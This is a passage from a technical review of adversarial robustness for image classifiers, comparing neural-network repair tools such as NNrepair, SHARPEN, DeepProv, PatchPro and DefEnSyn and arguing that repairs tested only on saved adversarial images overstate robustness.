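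| Seven layers, wider | 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| Seven layers | 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| Seven layers, wider | 8/255 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |

All the figures are percentages. Verification timed out on some images, so the wider network's robust accuracy at 2/255 could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 percent. At the customary 8/255 the range is narrow, but the networks have low robust accuracy. The RobustBench leader keeps 73.71 percent accuracy at 8/255 under the best known attack, about twice the most that could be proved for the networks in the table at that setting. Attacks are still the only practical way to measure the robustness of a network as large as the RobustBench leader.

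### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier's claim that an image is safe is much harder to check than an adversarial example, and verifiers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers while the network itself runs on rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every claim of safety to come with a proof that other software can check.

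One of the competition's tests contains planted adversarial examples that PGD is unlikely to find. Tjeng and colleagues had warned that someone could do something similar. Among the test's 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries linear bounds, found none. The counterexamples are real, although the α,β-CROWN team designed the test, which may have helped their tool.

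Even a correct counterexample may not be a mistake by the network. Afzal and colleagues looked at 695 images that α,β-CROWN found for one MNIST network at ε = 0.03. They judged the network's new label defensible for 79 of them, often because the original digit was ambiguous, such as a 0 that could pass for a 6.

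## Repairs tested on saved adversarial images

Adversarial training and certified training both build a robust network from the start. Someone who already has a trained network may prefer to repair it, because some repair tools finish in under a minute, while adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Why repair, and how

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, argue that retraining can be difficult and expensive, and isn't guaranteed to remove the fault. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, say that it may also produce a network quite different from the original, wasting the effort of the original training. The lack of a guarantee is a weak reason to prefer repair, because most repair methods don't guarantee a fix either. The next section covers those that do.

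Most repair methods follow the sequence that programmers use for debugging: find the part responsible, change it, and check that everything else still works. CARE, the tool that Sun, Sun and colleagues built, does this in five steps:

1. Check whether the network violates the required property, and record its accuracy.
2. Estimate how much each hidden unit contributes to the fault, by forcing the unit's output to chosen values and measuring the average effect on the result.
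3. Select the 10 percent of units with the largest effect.
4. Search for better weights for those units with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move around and are drawn towards the best ones found so far.
5. Check the property and the accuracy again, and reject the repair if accuracy has dropped too far.

CARE's inventors tested it on unfair decisions, violations of safety rules and backdoors, but not on adversarial examples. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a white square in one corner, that makes a network give a label chosen by someone who tampered with its training data. Arachne, an earlier tool, also searches for new weights. According to Usman and colleagues, it corrects errors on a particular label by changing weights that feed the output layer.

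Other tools retrain the network on extra data or attach new parts to it. In *AIREPAIR*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran three tools, one of each kind, on the same eight image classifiers and found no single best method. DeepRepair, a retraining tool, added 11 to 21 percentage points on three CIFAR-100 networks with clean accuracy below 50 percent. All three tools lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on the best CIFAR-10 network, which started at 94.42 percent. The researchers also measured how often a network's probabilities met a logical rule, which they treated as a sign of robustness, but they did not measure accuracy under attack.

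### NNrepair

NNrepair finds new weights by solving constraints. Usman and colleagues explain it with a tiny network whose last layer computes two scores from the outputs of two units, $N_2$ and $N_3$:

$$y_0 = -1.5\,N_2 + 2\,N_3, \qquad y_1 = 2.5\,N_2 + 1.5\,N_3.$$

The network predicts the class with the higher score. It correctly puts the input (0, 1) in class 1. For the nearby input (0.6, 1), which also belongs to class 1, $N_2$ is 0.33 and $N_3$ is 3.2. The scores are 5.905 for class 0 and 5.625 for class 1, so the network wrongly predicts class 0.

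To locate the fault, NNrepair compares how strongly each connection acts on inputs the network gets wrong, $F$, and on inputs it gets right, $P$. For a connection with weight $w_i$ from unit $N_i$, the defect score is

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{X \in F} |N_i(X)\,w_i| \; - \; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{X \in P} |N_i(X)\,w_i|.$$

The connection from $N_3$ to $y_1$ scores 0.45 and the one from $N_2$ scores −2.75, so NNrepair changes the weight of the $N_3$ connection from 1.5 to $1.5 + \delta$.

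The earlier layers stay as they are, so $N_2$ and $N_3$ are fixed numbers for each input and every requirement is a linear constraint on δ. Correcting the failing input requires

$$0.825 + 3.2\,(1.5 + \delta) > 5.905,$$

or δ > 0.0875. The inputs that the network correctly puts in class 0 all have $N_2 = 0$, so they stay correct as long as δ is below 0.5. The solver picks δ = 0.1.

NNrepair can also change an inner layer, where there is no label to aim for. It instead uses activation patterns, which record whether each unit is usually on or off when the network recognises a class correctly. If a unit is off for most correctly recognised 7s but on for a misread 7, it is suspect, and the constraints require it to switch off.

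Correcting all ten classes at once would be too hard for the solver, so NNrepair solves a separate problem for each class. This produces ten "experts", copies of the network that are each better at recognising one class. An expert on 7s may also label too many other digits as 7, so the tool has to combine the experts. It can run all ten and resolve disagreements by confidence, by a vote or by falling back on the original network. It can also merge their changes into one network, which is easy at the last layer because each expert changes connections to a different output.

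### What NNrepair achieved

Usman and colleagues tested NNrepair on adversarial examples made with FGSM, a one-step attack, at ε = 0.05. They cite TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* for the attack, which it demonstrates on one photograph of a Labrador. The tutorial's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.05 is half as large relative to the range as it would be on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

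They altered the training and test images, used some of the altered training images for the repair, and measured the result on the altered test images. For a last-layer repair, each expert needed only five failing images, some correctly classified ones and five adjustable weights. With more images or weights, the solver often found no solution. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the best repair of each kind.

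| Network | Layer repaired | Saved adversarial images | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Last | 28.37 → 38.77 | 97.87 → 94.73 |
| MNIST | Inner | 28.37 → 32.24 | 97.87 → 93.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last | 35.96 → 36.23 | 81.04 → 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inner | 35.96 → 36.30 | 81.04 → 80.97 |

On MNIST, the best repair raised accuracy on the adversarial images by 10.40 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.14 points. On CIFAR-10, the gain on the adversarial images was 0.34 points, but the paper's detailed results include a better repair, which raised accuracy on those images to 37.96 percent and lowered clean accuracy to 80.59 percent.

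The MNIST network was surprisingly weak before any repair. Under FGSM at ε = 0.05, it classified 28.37 percent of digits correctly, compared with 95.03 percent for Hummel and colleagues' ordinary network. Either this network was unusually fragile or the two tests differed in some other way.

Usman and colleagues made the adversarial images before repairing the networks and do not report attacking the networks afterward. They acknowledge that the gains on larger networks were small and that they could not claim to cover all attacks.

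### SHARPEN

In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a newer tool called SHARPEN. It locates faults with Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. SHARPEN treats the network's units as the players and its output as the winnings. Exact values would take far too long to compute, so it approximates them with one backward pass through the network. It then ranks the layers, and the units within the highest-ranked layers, by how much their contributions differ between faulty and normal behaviour.

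SHARPEN then looks for a change δ to the weights of those units that minimises

$$D(\delta) = w_1 \frac{L_{\text{fault}}(\delta)}{L_{\text{fault}}(0)} + w_2\, L_{\text{acc}}(\delta) + w_3 \frac{L_{\text{act}}(\delta)}{L_{\text{act}}(0)} + w_4 \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The four terms penalise any remaining fault, loss of clean accuracy, unusual activations and large weight changes. In adversarial repair, the fault is the attack's success rate on a collection of adversarial images. The search method, CMA-ES, needs no gradients. It samples a group of candidate changes, scores them and shifts the next group towards the best ones.

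Sun and colleagues made the images with FGSM at ε = 0.01 and 0.05, aiming for the label "airplane" on CIFAR-10. They kept the images that fooled the network and split them into a repair set and a test set. On a CIFAR-10 network called VGG13, the repair reduced attack success by 95.00 percent and clean accuracy by 0.66 percent. These are relative changes. The paper gives the initial success rate as 80 percent, so a 95 percent fall would leave about 4 percent. (A set containing only successful attacks should start at 100 percent, so the 80 percent may describe the attack before they removed the failures.)

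When SHARPEN's search adjusted randomly chosen units instead, attack success fell by only 0.48 percent, so the result depended on which units it adjusted.

Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the network labels the image "airplane". If the repaired network labels an altered cat "dog", the attack has failed by this definition, but the label is still an error in measuring robust accuracy. A lower success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the network labels more of the images correctly.

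They also report no new attack on the repaired network. The test images are separate from those used in the search, which guards against memorising particular images. But both sets come from the same attack on the same unrepaired network, so a repair that blocks that attack's usual direction can do well on both.

### A repair that moves the weakness

Suppose a classifier with two inputs calls a point $(a, b)$ positive when

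$$s(a,b) = 0.2a + b - 0.4$$

is greater than zero. The point (1, 0.3) belongs to the positive class and scores 0.1, so the classifier is right. An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.2 lowers both. This gives (0.8, 0.1), which scores −0.14, and the classifier is wrong.

The repairer saves that point and changes the classifier to

$$s'(a,b) = 0.2a - b + 0.2.$$

The saved point now scores 0.26 and the original point still scores 0.1, so the repair appears to work when tested on these two points. However, raising $b$ now lowers the score instead of raising it. A new attack lowers $a$ and raises $b$, reaching (0.8, 0.5), where the score is −0.14 again.

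The repair reflected the decision boundary across the line $b = 0.3$, so the L∞ distance from (1, 0.3) to the boundary is still 0.1/1.2, or about 0.083. Testing on a second saved point wouldn't reveal this. The original attack moves (1.2, 0.3), also a positive point, to (1, 0.1), which the repaired classifier scores at 0.3. But a fresh attack moves the same original point to (1, 0.5), which scores −0.1.

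A different repair would have helped. The table compares it with the other two classifiers.

| Classifier | Original point | Saved point | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair: $0.2a + b - 0.4$ | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Mirror-image repair: $0.2a - b + 0.2$ | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Larger constant: $0.2a + b - 0.2$ | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Raising the constant protects this point against every allowed change, though it might cause errors on negative points. A repairer who chose the repair with the higher score on the saved point would choose the useless one.

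The example is deliberately extreme, since few repairs would reverse an input's effect so neatly. But the small network from *NNrepair* has a similar problem. With δ = 0.1, the repaired network classifies (0.6, 1) correctly by a margin of only 0.04. The input (0.6, 0.9) is just as far from (0, 1) in the L∞ norm, but there the network scores class 0 at 5.82 and class 1 at 5.10. An attacker could therefore undo the correction by lowering the second coordinate from 1 to 0.9.

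Saved adversarial images still give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because each one stays within the allowed change. Under the budget that Usman and colleagues used, the repaired MNIST network's robust accuracy is at most 38.77 percent, up from a bound of 28.37 percent before the repair. Both bounds come from attacks on the unrepaired network, so the rise could reflect real robustness, a looser bound for the repaired network, or both.

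### Repairs tried against other attacks

DeepProv, a repair method by Ben Hmida and colleagues, gives some evidence on how well a repair guided by one attack works against others. It changes the outputs of selected units while the network runs, without changing the weights. To choose these units, it records how often and how strongly each unit responds to ordinary and adversarial images. A second network learns to tell the two kinds of recording apart, which shows which units and connections matter most.

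DeepProv switches off units that respond only to adversarial images. It replaces the output of other units with a value typical of ordinary images. It then tries the changes in turn and keeps those that gain more accuracy on adversarial images than they lose on ordinary ones.

For each image classifier, Ben Hmida and colleagues made six versions of this repair, each guided by a different attack, and tested every version against all six attacks. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Square Attack, Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, SPSA (which estimates gradients from the network's outputs) and SIT (which transforms blocks of an image to make attacks transfer better). The table gives accuracy on MNIST, in percent.

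| Attack guiding the repair | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | SPSA | Square | SIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5.89 | 3.50 | 40.56 | 4.14 | 38.43 | 53.33 |
| FGSM | 73.10 | 73.84 | 50.27 | 80.23 | 40.51 | 73.12 |
| PGD | 73.76 | 74.56 | 49.55 | 79.65 | 39.33 | 70.01 |
| Auto-PGD | 9.16 | 6.19 | 62.84 | 9.74 | 56.74 | 68.64 |
| SPSA | 71.21 | 72.45 | 25.21 | 87.54 | 27.56 | 65.12 |
| Square | 9.03 | 5.90 | 61.68 | 10.45 | 58.30 | 69.41 |
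| SIT | 73.15 | 56.82 | 53.01 | 12.16 | 48.23 | 78.68 |

Some repairs also worked well against attacks other than the one that guided them. The repair guided by FGSM worked about as well against PGD as the one guided by PGD. But the repair guided by Auto-PGD left the network with only 6.19 percent accuracy under PGD, and the repair guided by SPSA lowered accuracy from 40.56 to 25.21 percent under Auto-PGD and from 38.43 to 27.56 percent under Square Attack.

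Ben Hmida and colleagues highlight the gain against the attack that guided each repair. The lowest figure in each row matters more for robustness, because an attacker can choose any attack. By that measure, the repair guided by SPSA gives at most 25.21 percent, compared with 87.54 percent against SPSA alone. The repair guided by FGSM does best, at 40.51 percent, though using the most effective attack on each image could lower that figure.

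On the unrepaired network, FGSM reduced accuracy to 5.89 percent but Auto-PGD reduced it only to 40.56 percent, even though Auto-PGD is normally a much stronger attack. The paper gives only an upper limit of 0.3 for the perturbation budget, so Auto-PGD and Square Attack may have used smaller budgets than FGSM. If they didn't, something probably went wrong with them.

Repairs were harder on CIFAR-10, and Ben Hmida and colleagues added a detector so that DeepProv changes the network's behaviour only when an image looks adversarial. The repair guided by PGD then raised a ResNet18's accuracy under PGD from 3.14 to 63.29 percent. The higher figure can't be the network's robust accuracy if the budget was anywhere near 0.3, because attacks with about a fifth of that budget fooled even an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on more than 90 percent of images.

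The paper doesn't say whether these attacks were run again on the repaired networks. Even if they were, gradient attacks could fail on a network that isn't robust. When DeepProv replaces a unit's output with a fixed value, the gradient through that unit is zero, as with MeanSparse. A fair test of DeepProv would therefore need a smooth substitute for the gradient, and on CIFAR-10 the attack would also have to evade the detector.

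### The case for an outside judge

Researchers who choose both the repair and the test can end up fitting the repair to the test. For the last layer of the MNIST network, Usman and colleagues tried four different numbers of ordinary images, four ways of combining the experts, and a filter for weak experts switched on or off. Of these 32 combinations, they reported the one with the best accuracy on the adversarial test images, 38.77 percent. Combining the experts by vote, with the same number of ordinary images, gave 28.47 percent. They advise users to choose the method on a separate validation set, but they did not do this for their own headline figure.

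A repair is less likely to overfit by accident to an attack that was not used in the search for that repair. The attack is no longer an independent test if the repairer runs it after every adjustment and keeps the best result, as with defences tuned against AutoAttack.

Testing repairs with the same attack also makes results from different papers comparable. *NNrepair* reports a gain of 10.40 points in accuracy on all altered test images, SHARPEN's paper reports a 95 percent fall in one wrong answer on images selected for having fooled the network, and DeepProv's reports an accuracy of 74.56 percent at budgets up to 0.3. Nobody can tell from these figures which repair works best. Testing all three with AutoAttack would put their results on the same scale.

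*NNrepair* and SHARPEN's paper could have tested their repaired networks with fresh attacks, since AutoAttack has been available since 2020. SHARPEN's paper makes a useful comparison of its tool with six others on the same networks, but the ranking may depend on the saved images. On CIFAR-10, PIAT, a form of adversarial training, ranks behind SHARPEN, CARE and a gradient-based repair tool on a combined score for attack success and clean accuracy. Adversarial training has a good record against fresh attacks, but there is no comparable evidence for the three tools ranked above it. A fresh attack on all seven repaired networks could change the order.

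AutoAttack may be too strong to distinguish between ordinary networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares ways of designing and training image classifiers, used its own combination of FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without special protection to below 10 percent accuracy. In two of its comparisons, robustness improved under its own test but not under AutoAttack, although these differences were not statistically significant. Lowering the perturbation budget would separate weak networks without weakening the attack itself.

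If an outside laboratory published a set of saved images for every repairer to use, the tests would be independent and comparable. They would still not be enough, because an attacker who sees the repaired network will look for its new weakness, as the two-input example shows. Saved images test how well an attack on the old network transfers to the repaired one. Szegedy and colleagues found that such images often fail to transfer, so replacing a network with another ordinary one could look like a successful repair.

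### When a saved set is the right test

A repairer can reply that the aim was narrower than robustness against every allowed change. The owner of a network may have collected images it misread in real use and want it to classify those, and others like them, correctly. Programmers check a bug fix in a similar way, by rerunning the input that caused the bug and confirming that the program still passes its other tests. A saved set of images directly measures whether the repair met this aim, because the images held back from the repair show whether the correction extends beyond the examples used to make it.

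The argument is strongest for backdoors, because the attacker chose the trigger before the repair, so new images carrying the same white square are a fair test of whether that trigger still works. In *NNrepair*'s best result, which was for a backdoor, accuracy on MNIST digits with the trigger rose from 10.38 to 55.94 percent, while clean accuracy fell by 3.11 points. SHARPEN and CARE also deal with backdoors, which may explain why it seemed natural to test repairs for adversarial examples the same way.

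The experiments on NNrepair and SHARPEN support only the claim that the repaired networks correctly classify more images from one earlier FGSM attack, and an attacker doesn't have to reuse those images. Both papers go further. Usman and colleagues conclude that NNrepair can make a network robust against adversarial perturbations, and Sun and colleagues present SHARPEN's result as adversarial mitigation.

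Testing a repair on saved images also takes little compute. If the repair fails on many of them, the model's robust accuracy is already low and a longer attack is unnecessary. If it passes, the owner can test the same images again after later changes to check that old failures haven't returned.

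## Provable repairs and fresh attacks

Some repair tools provide a mathematical proof that the repaired network labels certain images correctly. If the proof covers only a list of images, an attacker may still find new ones that the network mislabels. If it also covers every change to a listed image within a set budget, no new attack within that budget can succeed on that image. Neither kind of proof covers attacks that start from images outside the list.

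### From listed images to whole regions

Suppose a classifier sees two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and its true class leads the only other class by

$$(1+\delta)\,a - b,$$

where δ is a weight change that the repairer chooses. Before the repair, δ is zero. The image (0.5, 0.6) has a lead of −0.1, so the classifier gets it wrong. Any δ above 0.2 corrects this, and a repairer who picks 0.25 can prove that the listed image is now right. But an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 can reach (0.4, 0.7), where the lead is still −0.2.

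The lead is linear in the pixels, so it is lowest at one of the region's four corners, and the repairer can protect the whole region by making the lead positive at all four. A positive lead at (0.4, 0.7) requires δ > 0.75, and the other three corners require less. With δ = 0.8, the classifier is right at every point in the region.

PRDNN (2021) and APRNN (2023) extend this idea to neural networks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* that both tools keep each rectified linear unit's on or off state fixed and change weights only in the last few layers. The network's output is then a linear function of the weight changes. Each listed image or corner adds linear constraints, and a linear programming solver looks for changes that satisfy them all. REASSURE (2022) leaves the weights unchanged and uses the solver to build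 a small patch network for each faulty image.

When a linear score is fixed, an attacker can find the worst corner from the signs of the weights, as FGSM does. A repair changes the weights, so any corner might turn out to be the worst, and PRDNN and APRNN therefore include every corner. A region in which $n$ pixels can change has $2^n$ corners. For 16 pixels that is 65,536, and APRNN needed more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory to repair one such region. All 784 pixels of an MNIST digit give about $10^{236}$ corners, too many for any computer to list. Holding the units fixed across a whole region can also leave the solver without a solution.

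On real images, these tools can usually prove only that the repaired network classifies the listed images correctly, and the repair may do little for accuracy on similar images. Ma and colleagues tried all three on MNIST digits with simulated fog, and each corrected all 100 listed digits. On other foggy digits, accuracy stayed at 23.20 percent with REASSURE and rose to 30.03 percent with PRDNN and 56.21 percent with APRNN.

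### Repairing one failure at a time

SpecRepair, which Bauer-Marquart and colleagues published in 2022, does not need to list corners. It searches the region for inputs that the network gets wrong, known as counterexamples, and repairs those:

1. Search the region for a counterexample.
2. Add it to the inputs that the network must get right, and retrain the network to meet that requirement with as little loss of performance as possible.
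3. Search again, and stop once a verifier has proved that no counterexamples remain.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked whether this loop must end. They write the repair as

$$\min_\theta \ J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta, x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in the region},$$

where θ stands for the weights, $J$ measures the loss of performance, and $g$ is negative wherever the network breaks the requirement. The region contains infinitely many points, but each round uses only the counterexamples found so far. The table gives the results. All rows except the last assume that every search returns the worst counterexample in the region.

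| Model | Region | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Bounded, with flat sides | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single rectified linear unit | Box | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | No |
| Any model, if the search may return any counterexample | Any | No |

For linear regression, the worst counterexample is always a corner of the allowed input region. Once a corner is on the list of counterexamples, the repaired model cannot fail there again, so repair must eventually end, although a box in 784 dimensions has 2^784 corners. For the robustness of neural networks, it is an open question whether repair always ends when the input region is bounded, as it is under an L∞ budget.

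The last row is based on a simple example. The model computes $\theta - x$, the result must not be negative for any $x$ between 0 and 1, and the repair should keep $\theta$ as close to zero as possible. The worst counterexample is $x = 1$, which immediately gives the answer, $\theta = 1$. But a search that may return any counterexample could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, always below 1/2. Each round raises $\theta$ only enough to cover the latest counterexample, so the loop never ends.

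In practice, on an MNIST network, a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample usually led to a faster repair than one that looked for the worst, even though the repair tended to take more rounds. Boetius and colleagues also tried searching with a form of PGD and calling the verifier only when PGD found nothing. PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse failures. But the verifier often found counterexamples that PGD had missed, so the repair had to continue.

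An attack tool can therefore do most of the searching inside the loop, but only the verifier can show that the chosen regions are repaired and the loop can stop. An attack tool is needed again afterwards to test the repaired network on images outside those regions, where nothing has been proved. That test should use an attack that the repairer did not use in the loop.

### PatchPro

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces PatchPro and was presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025. PatchPro leaves the original network $N$ unchanged and gives each listed image $x_i$ its own patch network $P_i$. When an input falls within ε of $x_i$, PatchPro adds the output of $P_i$ to the logits of $N$. On MNIST, each patch is a single linear layer from the 784 pixels to the ten logits.

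PatchPro trains the patch on a bound that covers the whole region instead of on individual images. For each wrong class $k$, the verifier DeepPoly computes a linear upper bound, $\alpha_k \cdot x + \beta_k$, on the amount by which $k$ leads the true class $y$. The loss adds up the highest values of these bounds over the region $B$, ignoring negative ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k \ne y} \max\left(0,\ \max_{x \in B}\left(\alpha_k \cdot x + \beta_k\right)\right).$$

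If one wrong class could score up to 0.3 above the true class and every other wrong class always scores below the true class, the loss is 0.3. When training brings the loss to zero, no wrong class can overtake the true one anywhere in the region, which proves that the patch works there. Because the bound's coefficients are known, PatchPro can find the worst corner directly, without checking every corner.

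If ten passes of training don't bring the loss to zero, PatchPro splits the region in two and trains on both halves. The loss may have stayed above zero only because DeepPoly's bounds were loose, and the bounds are tighter for each half. To choose which pixel's range to split, PatchPro multiplies each pixel's allowed range by the loss's sensitivity to that pixel and picks the pixel with the highest product.

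Chi and colleagues used PatchPro to repair three MNIST networks, with 50 to 1,000 listed images and budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. It corrected all the listed adversarial images without lowering clean accuracy, and 1,000 patches took between 12 and 21 minutes to train. This result counts only one saved adversarial image per region, but they also ran AutoAttack afresh on the repaired networks. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly for a convolutional MNIST network with 200 listed images and a budget of 0.1.

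| Tool | Listed adversarial images | Other saved images from the same regions | Listed images, AutoAttack | Test images, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100 | 73.2 | 0 | 0 |
| APRNN | 100 | 46.1 | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| REASSURE | 100 | 13.0 | 0 | 0 |
| CARE | 0 | 21.8 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| TRADES | 91.5 | 96.5 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| PatchPro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 |

PRDNN's row is the clearest case in this literature of a saved set of images giving the wrong impression of robustness. PRDNN corrected the network on every listed image and on nearly three quarters of the other saved images from the same regions, yet a fresh attack succeeded on every listed image. The guarantee was correct, but it covered only individual points, and AutoAttack found other points nearby that the network misclassified.

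The comparison is unfair to TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Chi and colleagues apparently trained it only on the listed images, since its running time rose steadily with the number of those images. In their CIFAR-10 tests with a perturbation budget of 8/255, TRADES kept at most 5.8 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04 percent under the same attack and budget.

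PatchPro's guarantee does not hold for larger networks. DeepPoly's bounds become too loose and too slow to compute over many layers, so the patches work on the output of the network's second-to-last layer. Chi and colleagues estimate the range of this output by making adversarial images with PGD and FGSM and recording the lowest and highest value of each feature. Other changes within the budget may produce values outside that range, so the proof no longer covers the whole region. In the abstract, they nevertheless claim provable repair on several high-dimensional datasets.

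On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255, a repaired VGG19 network kept 93.4 percent accuracy on the test images and a repaired ResNet18 kept 88.3 percent. These figures equal the networks' clean accuracies, so the attack did not lower accuracy at all. The VGG19 network, after about four minutes of training with 50 listed images, scored almost 20 points above the best result on RobustBench.

### How PatchPro chooses patches for other images

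For the listed regions, PatchPro needs only the incoming image, because it can check whether that image is within ε of a stored one. The MNIST guarantee therefore also holds in real use. This is a modest achievement, because a lookup table that returned the label of any listed image within ε of the input would do equally well on these regions. The method is interesting mainly for what it does on other images.

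There, PatchPro goes by the label that the original network gives to the unaltered image $x$. If that label is "cat", PatchPro adds every patch that it trained on a cat, and it keeps using those patches for all altered versions of $x$. The logits for an altered image are

$$N(x+\delta) + \sum_{j \in \tau(x)} P_j(x+\delta),$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the set of patches for the class that $N$ assigns to $x$. Robust accuracy, as defined in the first section, requires a classifier that sees only $x + \delta$. In this formula, the choice of patches also depends on $x$.

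That choice can reveal the correct label. Chi and colleagues trained each cat patch to make "cat" the top class throughout a region. If the cat patches together raise the cat logit by 50 for any picture, every cat picture that the original network classifies correctly will keep its label under any attack. Accuracy under attack will then equal clean accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10.

A deployed classifier may never receive the unaltered image. If the original network classifies an altered image of a cat as a dog, PatchPro will add the dog patches, and the repaired network will probably classify it as a dog too. Outside the listed regions, the repaired network's robust accuracy could therefore be close to that of the original, which is almost zero for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 8/255.

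Two other results fit this explanation. On the smaller of two fully connected MNIST networks, repaired with 50 listed images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 91.3 percent at a budget of 0.05, 96.3 at 0.1 and 96.5 at 0.3. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, though Chi and colleagues repaired the network separately for each budget. On CIFAR-10, they also tried a single patch for all images, which removes the choice between patches, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell to between 1.9 and 7.9 percent. They take this as evidence for using many patches. But the single patch also failed on most of the listed images, so the drop may be due to a badly trained patch rather than to removing the choice.

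Chi and colleagues acknowledge that PatchPro may choose the wrong patches for a misclassified image and then fail to protect it. They argue that PatchPro sets up the defence for an image before any attack occurs, and that if the incoming image is already adversarial, existing methods based on random sampling can detect it and recover its true class with high probability. But their experiments include no such detector, and earlier sections described several detectors that failed against attacks designed for them.

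A tailored attack would have to give the full system only the altered image and let the system choose the patches from that image. This choice jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker can do without one by running PGD on the original network until it gives a wrong label, then checking whether the full system gives the same label. If the system includes a detector, the attack must also evade it, averaging over the detector's random samples.

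An even simpler check on MNIST is to attack with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same solid grey. If accuracy stayed high, the system would have to be getting the answer from the unaltered image.

### ProRepair

ProRepair, from the 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues, changes the network's early layers instead of its last ones. For a faulty input, it first looks for a small box of feature values that the later layers provably classify correctly. It then trains the early layers until the input's features fall inside that box. To repair a whole region, it runs a counterexample loop that uses linear bounds to estimate where the network fails worst, repairs that point, and splits any region the verifier still can't prove safe. It returns a network only when the verifier has proved every region safe.

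ProRepair's adversarial tests use much smaller regions than usual because only some of the pixels can change. With 16 free pixels on MNIST and a budget of 0.1, ProRepair succeeded in all 20 trials and took less than a second each time. APRNN succeeded in 18, averaged more than 12,000 seconds per trial, and lowered clean accuracy by as much as 20.13 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, APRNN failed in all 20 trials with ten free values. ProRepair succeeded in 41 of 50 trials with 160 of an image's 3,072 values free, and the repaired networks kept a clean accuracy of about 76 percent.

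Ma and colleagues also let all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit change, and 49 of 50 repairs succeeded. Each pixel could change by at most 0.001, which is 1/300 of the usual budget. Neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so no other image that such a file could store falls within this limit.

Ma and colleagues name no attack tool for these repairs and report no robust accuracy on test images. A new attack inside a proved region would be redundant unless the verifier has a bug. But an attacker who can alter any pixel can go outside that region, and the results don't show how well the repaired networks would resist one. The repaired networks can't be compared with adversarially trained networks until someone attacks them at the usual perturbation limits.

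### DefEnSyn

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen presented DefEnSyn at the Static Analysis Symposium in 2025, in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*. The method offers no guarantee, but they did run new attacks on the repaired networks. DefEnSyn repairs a network by inserting a short program just before its last layer. One program for a CIFAR-10 network has three instructions: it sets feature 3 to feature 100 plus 3.267, feature 136 to feature 2 divided by feature 51, and feature 121 to −3.761.

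DefEnSyn tries up to a million programs of each length, from one instruction to ten. It scores them on 750 training images and on adversarial versions of those images, which it computes once against the unrepaired network. It keeps the 30 best programs that change different sets of features. Each time the network classifies an image, it picks one of the 30 at random.

The search thus relies on a saved adversarial set, but for the final test Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen ran a new attack on the repaired networks, using the Torchattacks version of Square Attack and 10,000 ImageNet test images. They attacked adversarially trained networks in the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

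| Network | Defence | Unaltered images | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | None | 79.72 | 7.69 |
| ConvNeXt | Adversarial training | 66.11 | 51.97 |
| ConvNeXt | DefEnSyn | 79.52 | 77.38 |
| DeiT | None | 79.21 | 4.99 |
| DeiT | Adversarial training | 67.23 | 54.36 |
| DeiT | DefEnSyn | 78.77 | 76.44 |

DefEnSyn kept over 20 points more accuracy than adversarial training under this attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It took about an hour per network, compared with almost two days for adversarial training. On a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it raised accuracy under Square Attack from 60.30 to 83.55 percent and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 85.53 percent. But 60.30 percent is suspiciously high for an undefended network at that budget, so Square Attack must have been searching badly even before the repair.

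Most of the gain probably comes from the random choice of program. When Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen used only the best program, accuracy under attack did not rise. They explain that an attacker who can query a fixed network many times adapts to it. When they replaced the chosen programs with random ones, clean accuracy on an ImageNet network fell from 71.88 to 27.09 percent, but Square Attack lowered it only to 26.21 percent. Random programs can hardly have made the network robust, so the noise must have disrupted the attack.

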